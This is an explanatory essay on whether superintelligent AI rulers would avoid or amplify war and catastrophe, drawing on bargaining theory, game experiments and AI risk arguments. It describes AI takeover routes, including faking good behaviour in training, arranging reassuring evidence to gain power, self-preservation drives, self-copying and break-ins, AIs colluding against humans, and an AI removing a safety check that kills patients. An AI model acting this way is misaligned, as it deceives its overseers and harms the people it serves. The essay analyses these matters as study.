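# Conflict and Catastrophic Decisions under Rule by Superintelligent AI

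## What would rule by superintelligent AI be, and what is disputed about it?

Rule by superintelligent AI is a hypothetical form of government in which AI systems far more capable than people have the final say over a society. Much of the writing about it concerns how it might begin. A separate dispute is over what such rulers would do once in power, especially whether they would start wars or make other decisions that ruin the people under them. One side expects very intelligent rulers to avoid disasters because they would see that disasters hurt rulers too. The other expects them to want much of what human rulers have wanted, and to fight over it faster and with better weapons.

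### Rulers and forms of rule

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy and politics. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026), a survey of expert views, sets a higher bar, using the term for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Such a system may consist of many copies of one AI model running at once. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, the AI that comes to dominate the United States consists of 400,000 copies with a shared memory. An AI ruler is an AI system or a group of them that holds final decision-making power over a society, including its use of force.

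An AI could hold final power without any constitution granting it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project illustrates this in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) with a child king who trusts a grand vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour has to study the vizier. An AI could likewise make the decisions while a human president signs every order. One commenter on the essay found such notions hard to define, since people already depend on others who could ruin them. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet nobody says that the shareholders have handed them control. The objection seems right about borderline cases. Advice may turn into rule gradually, as there are more and more decisions that no human reverses in practice.

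In a takeover, unlike a handover, AI systems gain governing power without the consent of the people they govern. In the transcript *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. In that world, anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have as much success as a private citizen who tried to stop the US military.

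In a handover, often called a "handoff," people deliberately give governing power to AI systems. *Against Against Handover*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president against four human politicians. The AI cannot lie, has no wants of its own, and holds policy views closer to the voter's than any rival's. Alexander asks whether the voter should still refuse it. The essay also describes milder and stranger versions, such as military AIs loyal to democracy itself rather than to any official, or a legislature in which each citizen's personally trained AI negotiates and votes on that citizen's behalf.

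Either a takeover or a handover can produce one ruler or several. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. Bostrom's AI example is a superintelligent machine that only enforces a few background conditions, such as general security, so its subjects hardly notice it.

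A multipolar world contains several AI rulers of comparable strength. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional world of this kind with three AIs. One has spread through the governments of more than a dozen countries, a second has gained control of much of China's military technology, and a third serves the United States.

We cannot tell whom a government serves from the number of its rulers. Inoue makes this point in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), using Aristotle's classification of regimes by how many govern and for whose benefit. A singleton might be a philosopher king or a tyrant, and a handful of AI rulers might form an aristocracy or an oligarchy. Inoue thinks competition pushes such a group towards oligarchy.

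### How AI systems could come to rule

The most familiar route is a sudden seizure of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out the usual argument. If AI systems come to outsmart people, and many of them pursue goals, some of which conflict with human interests, such systems may prefer a world they fully control. A clever system would see that open disobedience invites correction, so it would fake good behaviour during training and wait. Human oversight would offer little protection at that stage, because the overseers could no longer recognise bad behaviour.

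Gradual delegation does not require anyone to plot a takeover. People pass tasks to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they have passed on the decisions that matter. The early part of this process is already visible at companies that develop AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to write more than 90% of the code it adopts, and that the share of its AI research led by AI agents rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People at Anthropic and OpenAI look at less than 0.01% of what the agents do.

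A process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so once machines do most of the work, the remaining human steps account for most of the delay. Anthropic has said that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. Each further step handed to machines then speeds up the process more than the last one did, and a company that holds back falls behind its rivals.

All of this concerns research inside firms, where, as Pistillo and colleagues note, people still make the consequential decisions to proceed or stop. Extending it to governments is an inference. Amadori and colleagues offer some support for that inference by suggesting that military commanders may also fear that they cannot keep up with less hesitant competitors. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) compares the process to the self-driving car, whose driver becomes first a supervisor and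 then a passenger.

The third route is a deliberate grant of power. Kokotajlo gives two reasons people might choose it. An arms race could bring the world so close to a third world war that putting AIs in charge of diplomacy and strategy seems the better option. Or two states might want a permanent agreement that neither trusts the other's politicians to keep, and might trust suitably designed AIs to keep it. The research group Forethought argues for a grant on the broader ground that AIs would make much better decisions than people on a range of important subjects. The proposal's powerful opponents include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called turning governance over to AI "a bad idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

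Real histories could mix these routes. The essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* suggests that people might give up some control willingly at first, then find the change permanent and coercive. In AI 2027, the American AI could attempt an open coup, but that would be risky while people can still switch it off. Instead, it gives excellent advice, arranges reassuring evidence about itself, and lets officials grant it one power after another. This still counts as a takeover, because the officials thought they were agreeing to an obedient assistant rather than a ruler. Control could also return to people. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers AIs that conclude they are unfit to rule and hand power back, and advises people to keep their own institutions working in case that happens.

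### Why the question has become pressing

On 9 November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said the odds of takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hopes the risk is much lower because he expects them to take more care. AI systems now complete about 40% of a set of ten-hour freelance jobs acceptably, up from under 2% a year ago, according to figures from his second lecture reported in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

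Christiano said that no quantitative model or class of comparable past events supports any number for the risk he warned of. Infobae reports that in September he had put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. "High risk" can therefore describe something that the speaker thinks will probably not happen. Other experts are much further apart. Amadori and colleagues reproduce estimates of the risk of extinction that include zero from the computer scientist Yann LeCun and above 95% from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. These numbers also concern whether people will lose control, and are little help in judging whether the AIs that gained it would then keep the peace.

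### Two arguments from one starting point

The restraint argument holds that higher intelligence would lead AI rulers to avoid catastrophic decisions, meaning choices that kill a large share of people or permanently ruin their prospects. It does not assume that the rulers are kind. Its premises are these:

- R1. AI rulers are self-interested: they have goals of their own and want to keep the means of reaching them.
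- R2. War and other catastrophes destroy things that a self-interested ruler needs and endanger the ruler itself, so some alternative almost always serves it better.
- R3. The more intelligent a ruler is, the more reliably it foresees those losses and finds the alternative.
- R4. A ruler that has found a better alternative is able to secure it, and will choose it.

If all four are true, more intelligent rulers make fewer catastrophic decisions.

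The amplification argument reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI rulers would make conflicts more frequent, faster or more destructive:

- A1. AI rulers are self-interested, in the same sense as in R1.
- A2. They are also ambitious. They want power, resources and security that others want too, so their interests collide.
- A3. Higher intelligence gives a ruler better means of winning, and does not by itself change its goals or make its rivals trustworthy.
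- A4. AI rulers act so fast that neither people nor second thoughts can stop a conflict once it has started.

R1 and A1 are the same premise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives one reason to accept it in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*. He argues that developers train language models to imitate people, people act on goals, and a good imitator of a goal-driven system is likely to acquire similar goals and pursue them on its own behalf. If the premise is false, both arguments fail. Neither argument applies to Alexander's imaginary president, which wants nothing for itself, and the case for trusting it has to rest on its good character.

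A2 does not contradict R2 either, because two states can want the same province and both be worse off for fighting over it. The disagreement begins at R4. On the restraint view, a ruler clever enough to see a better outcome than war will generally achieve that outcome. On the amplification view, seeing it is easier than achieving it, because the ruler must also trust a rival to keep the bargain, and must do so while there is still time to avoid war.

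Both conclusions can be true. If intelligence halved the number of wars in a century and tripled the deaths in each, restraint would have made war less frequent, as predicted, but 50% more people would have died.

R2 also doesn't specify who bears the losses. *AGI and war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that the restraint view is reasonable, since powerful countries today mostly find trade with weak ones more profitable than conquest. The essay explains that most of the value in a modern economy comes from human work, so a conqueror who dooms the inhabitants destroys what was worth taking. Advanced AI could change that. If machines did the work, R2 might still hold between two AI rulers with expensive datacentres to lose, but fail for an AI ruler facing a human population.

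### Three separate questions

The question of whether AI rulers would be peaceful combines at least three questions: whether they would fight each other, whether they would fight people, and whether they would make catastrophic decisions without any war.

The three-way scenario by the AI Futures Project shows how much the first two can differ. Two of its AIs arm themselves through the states that host them and stir up hostility between countries, because their best hope of takeover is a war among humans. They estimate their chance of success at only 10%. When the United States responds to an attack with restraint, they offer the American AI a settlement instead. One of them receives half of outer space, the other receives a quarter, and the American AI keeps the last quarter, together with Earth, for the United States and its allies. The AIs never go to war with one another, but people lose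 three quarters of outer space in a settlement that almost none of them know about.

AI 2027 describes a darker version, in which the American and Chinese AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans. They stay at peace, but a successor they design together later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Stories like these cannot show that such an outcome is likely, but they do show that it is coherent, so we cannot infer that humans would be safe just because the AIs ruling them are at peace.

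An AI ruler need not be hostile to cause ruin without war, either. Kokotajlo compares choosing an AI ruler to a charity board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and obey every order but have a taste for risk that the board does not share, and the organisation may one day collapse as a result, even though its leader is loyal. In the AI Futures scenario, an AI speeds up a hospital's software by removing a rarely triggered safety check, knowing that overdoses could follow, and four patients die. Amadori and colleagues describe a superintelligence that covers the Earth's surface with datacentres and power plants because its goals require them. A singleton would have no rival to fight, so the first question would disappear, but the other two would remain.

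### What could count as evidence

Nobody has observed a superintelligent ruler, so all the evidence is indirect. The scenarios are the weakest evidence. Inoue classes them as thought experiments, which by definition no one can test empirically. Kokotajlo says in a comment on the three-way scenario that sudden upheaval followed by a grand treaty comes up quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, but this reflects how human players imagine AIs.

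Theory is more useful, because political scientists and economists have worked out conditions under which rational parties fight although both would gain from a settlement, and their reasoning does not depend on the parties being human. But their results are conditional. A proof that parties of a certain kind will settle does not show whether AI rulers would be of that kind.

Some arguments fill in the missing facts by analogy with humans, which assumes that what is true of humans will also be true of AI. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that different species and different human groups have often had conflicting goals and still reached arrangements short of catastrophe. It predicts that an AI with goals unlike ours would cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. The historical record is real, but the groups in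 it often needed one another's labour or could not destroy one another without heavy losses, and superintelligence might remove both conditions.

Experiments on current models come closest to the subject in one respect, because they record what AI systems actually do. Researchers put language models in charge of simulated states or small artificial societies and count how often they attack, bargain or cooperate. But the models are not superintelligent, and their choices have no real consequences. Pistillo and colleagues point out that models are also increasingly able to recognise a test and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that keeps the peace in a simulation might therefore act differently with real weapons.

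## Why might a more intelligent ruler avoid catastrophic decisions?

One argument for restraint is that neither side gets to keep what a war destroys, so even a selfish ruler should prefer to bargain. Its defenders add that a superintelligent ruler would make fewer of the mistakes that lead human governments into pointless wars. Some also expect it to be wise or kind, but there is much less reason to expect kindness than prudence.

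### The price of fighting

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) turned the point about destruction into a simple model. Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 100. They can divide it in any proportion or fight, in which case the winner takes all of it. Fighting harms both sides, whoever wins. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and war would do each side harm worth 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

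If A expects 50 from fighting over a prize of 100 and B expects 30, the war costs them the remaining 20. Both would do better with any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest. These settlements make up the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability p, and the costs to A and B are a and b as fractions of the prize, A's share can run from p − a to p + b. The width of this range is a + b, the total cost of war, so a more destructive war widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

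War makes sense for a ruler only if it expects to do better by fighting than by accepting any available settlement. A expects to come out 50 ahead if it fights, which is better than walking away with nothing but worse than accepting 60. Even if A wins, it ends up with 90, and it would have had 100 if B had surrendered everything at the start.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this result, and thinks none of them is especially strong. First, the sides must know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Second, they must not enjoy gambling with what is at stake. If they dislike it, the range of settlements that both prefer to war gets wider, because a cautious ruler might take a certain 55% of the prize over a 60% chance of all of it, even if fighting destroyed nothing. Third, they must be able to divide the prize. Fearon doubts that many disputes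 are truly indivisible, because the parties can usually pay each other, bring in other issues or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by sharing out construction contracts by lottery. Nationalism makes it hard for modern governments to sell or swap territory as princes once did, but AI rulers might not have that difficulty when dividing electricity or computing power.

The settlement also exists for two moderately sensible human governments, yet human governments have fought many wars. For greater intelligence to make a difference, it has to make rulers more like the calm, accurate bargainers in the model.

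### Fewer errors

A miscalculation can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose A correctly puts its chance of winning at 60%, but B puts its own chance at 70% when it is really 40%. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, so A still wants at least 50 and B now wants at least 60, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. With these losses, agreement is impossible whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120%. If B had overrated itself by only 10 points, the estimates would have added up to 110%, leaving 10 to bargain over. The expected losses from war therefore leave room for some error, and rulers who forecast well are less likely to exceed it.

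Fearon gives three reasons why leaders might disagree about who would win a war. Emotion may bias their estimates, for instance if they believe their own rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. Their analysts may reach different conclusions because the world is very complicated. Or each side may know things that the other does not. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whose work Fearon discusses, blamed much of this disagreement on emotion, including patriotic fervour and leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the blog Strange Cities, adds stress as another cause.

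An AI ruler would not become sleep-deprived during a crisis, and it could consider far more of the ways a war might go. Fearon draws on economist John Harsanyi's argument that two truly rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities. If very intelligent rulers came close to that standard, wishful thinking and bad analysis would no longer cause wars. Rulers would still have private knowledge, which is one reason bargaining can fail even between rational parties.

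Better judgement may not prevent catastrophic decisions if the problems also get harder. The Strange Cities essay warns that people might make big errors during rapid AI progress if the situation becomes much harder to understand and they have no record of similar situations to learn from. AI rulers would be better at prediction, but much of what they had to predict would be the behaviour of equally clever AIs.

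The other complication is that a ruler might like risk, which is a preference rather than an error. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler. He doubts that there have been many such leaders, and names Hitler as a possible exception. A ruler like that might know that its chance of victory was 60% and still turn down a guaranteed 70, the most that B would ever offer. More intelligence would improve its estimate of the odds but would not make it dislike risk.

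### Clever players in the laboratory

There is some direct evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate, at least in games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both cheat than if neither does. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave university students a reasoning test and then had them play this game repeatedly, with high and low scorers in separate sessions. The students were not told why they had been separated. The whole project, including several other games and groupings, had 792 participants.

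Two players who cooperated earned 48 points each, and two who cheated earned 25 each. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 50 and the partner earned 12. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. Cheating on a cooperative partner therefore gained a player 2 points immediately but risked losing 23 points in every later round.

Both groups cooperated at about the same rate at first. Over time, the high scorers' rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%. Proto and colleagues found no sign that the high scorers were nicer. The two groups were equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or felt good, and the high scorers punished cheating at least as often. Much of the gap arose because low scorers broke off working cooperation to gain 2 points. In games without this kind of temptation, the two groups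 did about equally well once they had coordinated. This is good evidence for a modest version of the restraint argument, that intelligence helps people stick to a policy that serves their own interests.

A variation on the experiment is less encouraging. When the chance of another round fell from 75% to 50%, the high scorers cooperated about as rarely as the low scorers, except in one unusual session. Yet cheating still lost more than it gained if the partner would respond by cheating from then on. A cheat gained 2 points but lost an average of 23, because players could expect one further round. Even the high scorers mostly failed to reach the better outcome available to them, so R4, the premise that a ruler who has found a better alternative can secure it, did not hold for them.

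An AI ruler would be more intelligent than the people it ruled, so games between unequal players are more relevant to that case. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), 214 people played in groups that either separated high and low scorers on an intelligence test or mixed them. Average earnings and cooperation were higher in the mixed groups, where low scorers learned to cooperate from high scorers. High scorers earned somewhat less in the mixed groups than in the separate ones, and were slower to forgive a partner who had cheated.

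Those players did not know how their partners had scored. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when players do know. They ran a prisoner's dilemma with 100 participants, and in half of the experiment each player saw their own score and roughly where their partner's lay. Among players who could see that they had scored higher than their partner, the odds of opening with cooperation fell by almost 80%, which the researchers estimate as a drop in probability of about 12.5 percentage points. The lower-scoring partners lost money as a result.

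A second game, with 170 participants, had two good outcomes, each favouring a different player. Once the players could see the scores, the cleverer ones pushed harder for the outcome they preferred. They did not get it more often, and the pairs more often failed to coordinate. When Lambrecht and colleagues made the outcomes more unequal, so that giving way meant losing more, showing the scores no longer significantly disrupted coordination. One explanation they offer is that the cleverer players expected more resistance. If so, an AI ruler might have less reason to hold back when the population is too weak to resist it.

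Only some of this applies to AI. The participants were students with similar minds, playing for about €10 to €25. Their errors seem to have come from lapses of memory and attention, and an AI might avoid those lapses but make different errors. The participants also had equal power within the game, and nobody could get rid of a partner and keep all the points. The experiments support the claim that intelligence helps when both sides will need each other for many rounds, but a ruler that no longer needed people would not be in that situation.

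### Does intelligence make a ruler good?

Some people expect greater intelligence to bring kindness as well as prudence. In a 2026 column for Arab News, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh writes that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest and most peaceful. He suggests that a mind far beyond ours might find cruelty and domination self-defeating, though he admits that nobody knows. But he uses "intelligence" in an unusual sense, linking it to seeing things from other people's point of view and being averse to needless suffering. If kindness is partly built into his definition, we should expect the people he considers most intelligent to be kind. We would still need to know whether the systems AI companies are building will be intelligent in his sense.

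In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira, 2026), the exercise scientist and AI commentator Mike Israetel notes that people can reflect on their desires and overrule some of them. He finds it absurd that a far wiser superintelligence could examine its own workings and still be unable to drop a pointless desire to make paperclips. Craig Kaplan, an AI researcher who studied under the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, told Shapira in another debate that intelligent beings become more thoughtful as they become smarter. He expects a superintelligence to realise that killing everybody is not a good purpose, much as people who come across a nice flower do not wipe out all flowers.

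*Against Coercion* (2026) gives a more careful philosophical version of this argument. It starts from moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, an AI has a decent chance of discovering them, just as it can discover theorems. If it is also a moral agent, it will adopt them as its values, whether or not its designers want it to.

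Even if moral realism is true, an AI could know exactly what morality requires and not do it. *Against Coercion* itself points out that we can break moral laws, unlike physical laws, and that this is why we can be praised or blamed. A ruler that did follow the true morality might also reach conclusions people would dislike, such as that we take up too much of the planet.

The standard answer to all these views is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence, in this argument, is skill at finding means to ends, and that skill does not determine which ends an agent has.

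*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants only paperclips and is about to turn you into some. If the AI has made an arithmetical mistake, you might survive by pointing it out. Otherwise, nothing you say will matter to it unless you can show that sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips.

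The same example suggests an answer to Israetel. If the AI could rewrite its own desires and considered switching from paperclips to thumbtacks, its only standard for judging the switch would be the number of paperclips, so it would almost certainly decide against it. People usually overrule a desire for the sake of something they want more, such as health or self-respect, but an AI that wanted only one thing would have no other desire to weigh against it.

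### How much the thesis proves

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states it cautiously, as the claim that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good. We therefore can't infer that an AI will be kind from the fact that it is superintelligent. But the thesis does not imply that a superintelligence will be unkind, or that developers cannot build a kind one.

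Some critics reject the separation between intelligence and values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence has involved values from the start. This seems right about animals, but an AI system gets its abilities from training rather than from a struggle to stay alive. Even if intelligence always comes with values, those values may not be peaceful, since evolution also produced animals that fight over territory.

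*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence would understand morality as poorly as the machine in the paperclip story, which takes a crude instruction literally. It notes that language models already show a high degree of moral understanding and are much less likely to exploit a badly worded request. This makes it less likely that a ruler would ruin people by misunderstanding what they asked for. It does less to rule out a ruler that understands perfectly well and has other aims. The paper acknowledges that such aims could be hard to detect, since a system that wanted to disempower people would gain nothing by telling us so.

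*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) separates understanding from aims differently. It defines intelligence as pursuing a given goal well, and wisdom as questioning whether the goal is worth pursuing. It argues that wisdom cannot simply be more intelligence, because then the orthogonality thesis would be false. Someone like Kaplan, who doubts the thesis, has no reason to accept this argument. The distinction is still useful because it clarifies what defenders of the moral-insight view must establish, namely that making a system better at pursuing goals also makes it better at questioning them.

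Miller and colleagues accept most of Bostrom's thesis but argue that it fails in some environments. In their illustrative story, the paperclip AI is still weak enough for its programmers to switch off. They would not believe a promise to care about them, so it changes its goals, giving half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want. Later it gives a third each to paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing of humanity. Because of these changes, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes strong enough to do so.

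For this to work, others must be able to see at least part of the AI's goals, and the AI must have reason to care how they treat it. Miller and colleagues say that an AI that was by far the most powerful agent would have no such reason, and that the thesis would then apply in full. Their argument gives some hope about rulers that have to deal with equals, or that were still weak when they bargained with people, but none about a singleton that rose to power so quickly that it never had to bargain.

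### Bad by whose standards?

Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, expects a complete handover to AI to be humanity's salvation. In The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), a podcast transcript, he argues that intelligent beings avoid waste, so a superintelligent AI would not kill a million people because that would waste energy, explosives, money and people. His host, Steven Bartlett, asks whether an AI devoted to efficiency would object to him having children, since they would be an inefficiency too. Gawdat answers that this follows only if you assume life is an inefficiency.

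Killing people is wasteful only if the ruler values them or has a use for them, and its intelligence does not determine whether it does. Prudence would therefore lead the ruler to avoid a catastrophe only if the catastrophe were bad by its own standards, and a famine among people it neither valued nor had a use for might not be.

Fearon's model shows how much it matters whether rulers care about their subjects' losses. He sets aside leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the losses, although he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. Suppose A and B are AI rulers, and that of the 10 each would lose in a war, 8 falls on subjects they don't care about. Each ruler then counts a loss of only 2, and the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to 58–62. They still have reason to settle, but their margin for error has fallen from 20 percentage points to 4, so they would need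 much more accurate forecasts to be as safe as before.

People bargaining directly with an AI ruler could do far worse. If the two sides were dividing something worth 100, and the ruler had a 99% chance of winning all of it in a war but would lose 1 by fighting, it could expect 98 from the war and would accept no less in a settlement. Both sides would still prefer some settlements to war, but these would leave people with at most 2.

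## Would AI rulers have self-interest and ambition?

The restraint and amplification arguments both depend on AI rulers having interests of their own, and the amplification argument also depends on their being ambitious. Self-interest and ambition cover at least three motives, and a ruler could have one without the others. Self-preservation is wanting to continue existing. Resource-seeking is wanting more of whatever is useful, such as electricity, computing power or territory. The wish for rank is wanting to stand above others and, in its harsher form, to dominate them.

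A ruler that invades a province for its grain might accept a treaty that delivers the grain, but the treaty would not satisfy a ruler that invades to prove its superiority. Two rulers can also share a power grid and leave each other alive, but they cannot both rank first, so a desire for rank makes conflicts harder to settle.

### Survival and resources as means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Imagine an AI ruler whose only goal is to eliminate malaria. If someone switches it off, it cannot finish, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also needs laboratories, money and electricity. If its goal were to prove theorems or to cover the world in statues, it would have the same two reasons, without any fear of death or love of wealth. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro concluded in 2008 that AIs "will have a strong drive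 toward self-preservation" unless someone explicitly builds them otherwise, in a passage quoted by Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* also lists keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and improving one's technology as such means. A love of rank is not among them, because being superior to others is only sometimes useful. The malaria ruler might want a larger army than its neighbour so that the neighbour can't interfere, and to the neighbour this would look like ambition. But the ruler would give up its lead if it found a way to be safe that took fewer resources.

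All of this assumes that the AI has a lasting goal. The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the word "goal" means a lasting drive tied to a sense of self when people apply it to evolved creatures, but only a narrow, context-dependent target when they apply it to AI systems. An AI translating a letter, for example, has no need to be running tomorrow, and a language model does nothing unless someone prompts it.

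Boudry is right that intelligence alone does not supply a lasting goal, but governing a country might, because a ruler has to carry out plans over decades. One commenter on the essay points out that AI agents already pursue goals over increasingly long periods. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to how AI rulers would behave than to how chatbots do. It would still be a weak guide if the ruler's designers had made standing down on request part of its goal.

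### Selection among competing systems

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues that competition could put a selfish AI in charge even if nobody intended to build one. If several superintelligent systems compete for computing power, one that is slightly more self-interested than the rest will take slightly more of it. That makes it more capable, so it can take even more. For example, if two systems start out equal and one grows 1% faster in each round, it will be about 2.7 times as large as the other after 100 rounds and about 145 times as large after 500.

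Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, gave the general form of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry and Friederich explain, he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when animals help relatives or can expect favours in return, and Hendrycks doubts that these would apply to AIs far superior to people.

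Unlike instrumental convergence, selection could produce a desire for rank for its own sake. In species where the strongest males get most of the mates, a male that enjoys winning fights leaves more offspring, whether or not he wants offspring. A desire to outrank rivals could spread among AIs in the same way if rank itself led to more copies, but so far this is only a possibility.

### The case for domesticated AI

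The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the opposing case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together among our primate ancestors. They compare intelligence to a pair of horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. The instinct to survive, they argue, came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

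Zador and LeCun argue that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and they cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over females.

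This argument is persuasive about rank but less so about survival and resources. Zador and LeCun agree with Bostrom that intelligence provides the means but not the goal. But an AI without a survival instinct would still have a reason to survive if surviving helped it do something else. They also expect robots to remain under human command even in the worst case, so they don't address an AI that already rules.

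Hendrycks disputes the claim that AI escapes natural selection. Boudry and Friederich try to show, without relying on that claim, that AI need not become self-interested. They accept that AI development may technically meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, small blind changes accumulate as individuals inherit traits from one or two parents. AI development is less Darwinian because engineers can partly predict what a change will do, redesign a system from scratch, and borrow ideas from unrelated systems.

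Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AIs to the domestication of dogs. Dogs also went through intense selection, but people chose which dogs bred and could favour the docile ones. Companies competing fiercely to sell AI might likewise compete to make it obedient. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs that "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision would be a grave danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry adds that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

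### How close is feral AI?

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in PNAS that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They distinguish a "breeder" setting, in which people control which systems reproduce, from an open "ecosystem". One of their concerns, described in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, is that an AI could look for code that would help it survive and add that code to itself, much as bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different bacteria. Boudry and Friederich treat such borrowing as a sign that AI evolution is not very Darwinian, because it mixes lines of descent. They may be right, but borrowing could still combine dangerous traits sooner.

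Boudry answers in the same journal that today's AI is fully domesticated and that the paper overstates how near the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do it. They say such copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though they do not attribute the copying itself to evolution.

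Boudry replies that breeders chose dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. This is less comforting than he suggests, because a breeder who misjudged a dog could try again with another, whereas people might not get a second chance after misjudging an AI ruler.

He also denies that AI deception is self-interested. A moth's deceptive wing pattern benefits the genes behind it, because moths that fool predators leave more offspring. A language model in use gains nothing comparable by fooling someone. That seems right about a finished model. During training, however, fooling whoever scores the model can earn it a higher score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

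The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which would address the danger that most worries Müller and colleagues. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators also need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to require such controls.

The domestication argument is weaker for an AI ruler, because the argument depends on humans choosing which systems to build and copy. An AI with final power would make that choice itself. It might keep choosing docile systems, but people could no longer correct it if it didn't. Several AI rulers competing for computing power would be close to the situation Hinton describes, even if each had been docile when it took power.

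### Ambition copied from people

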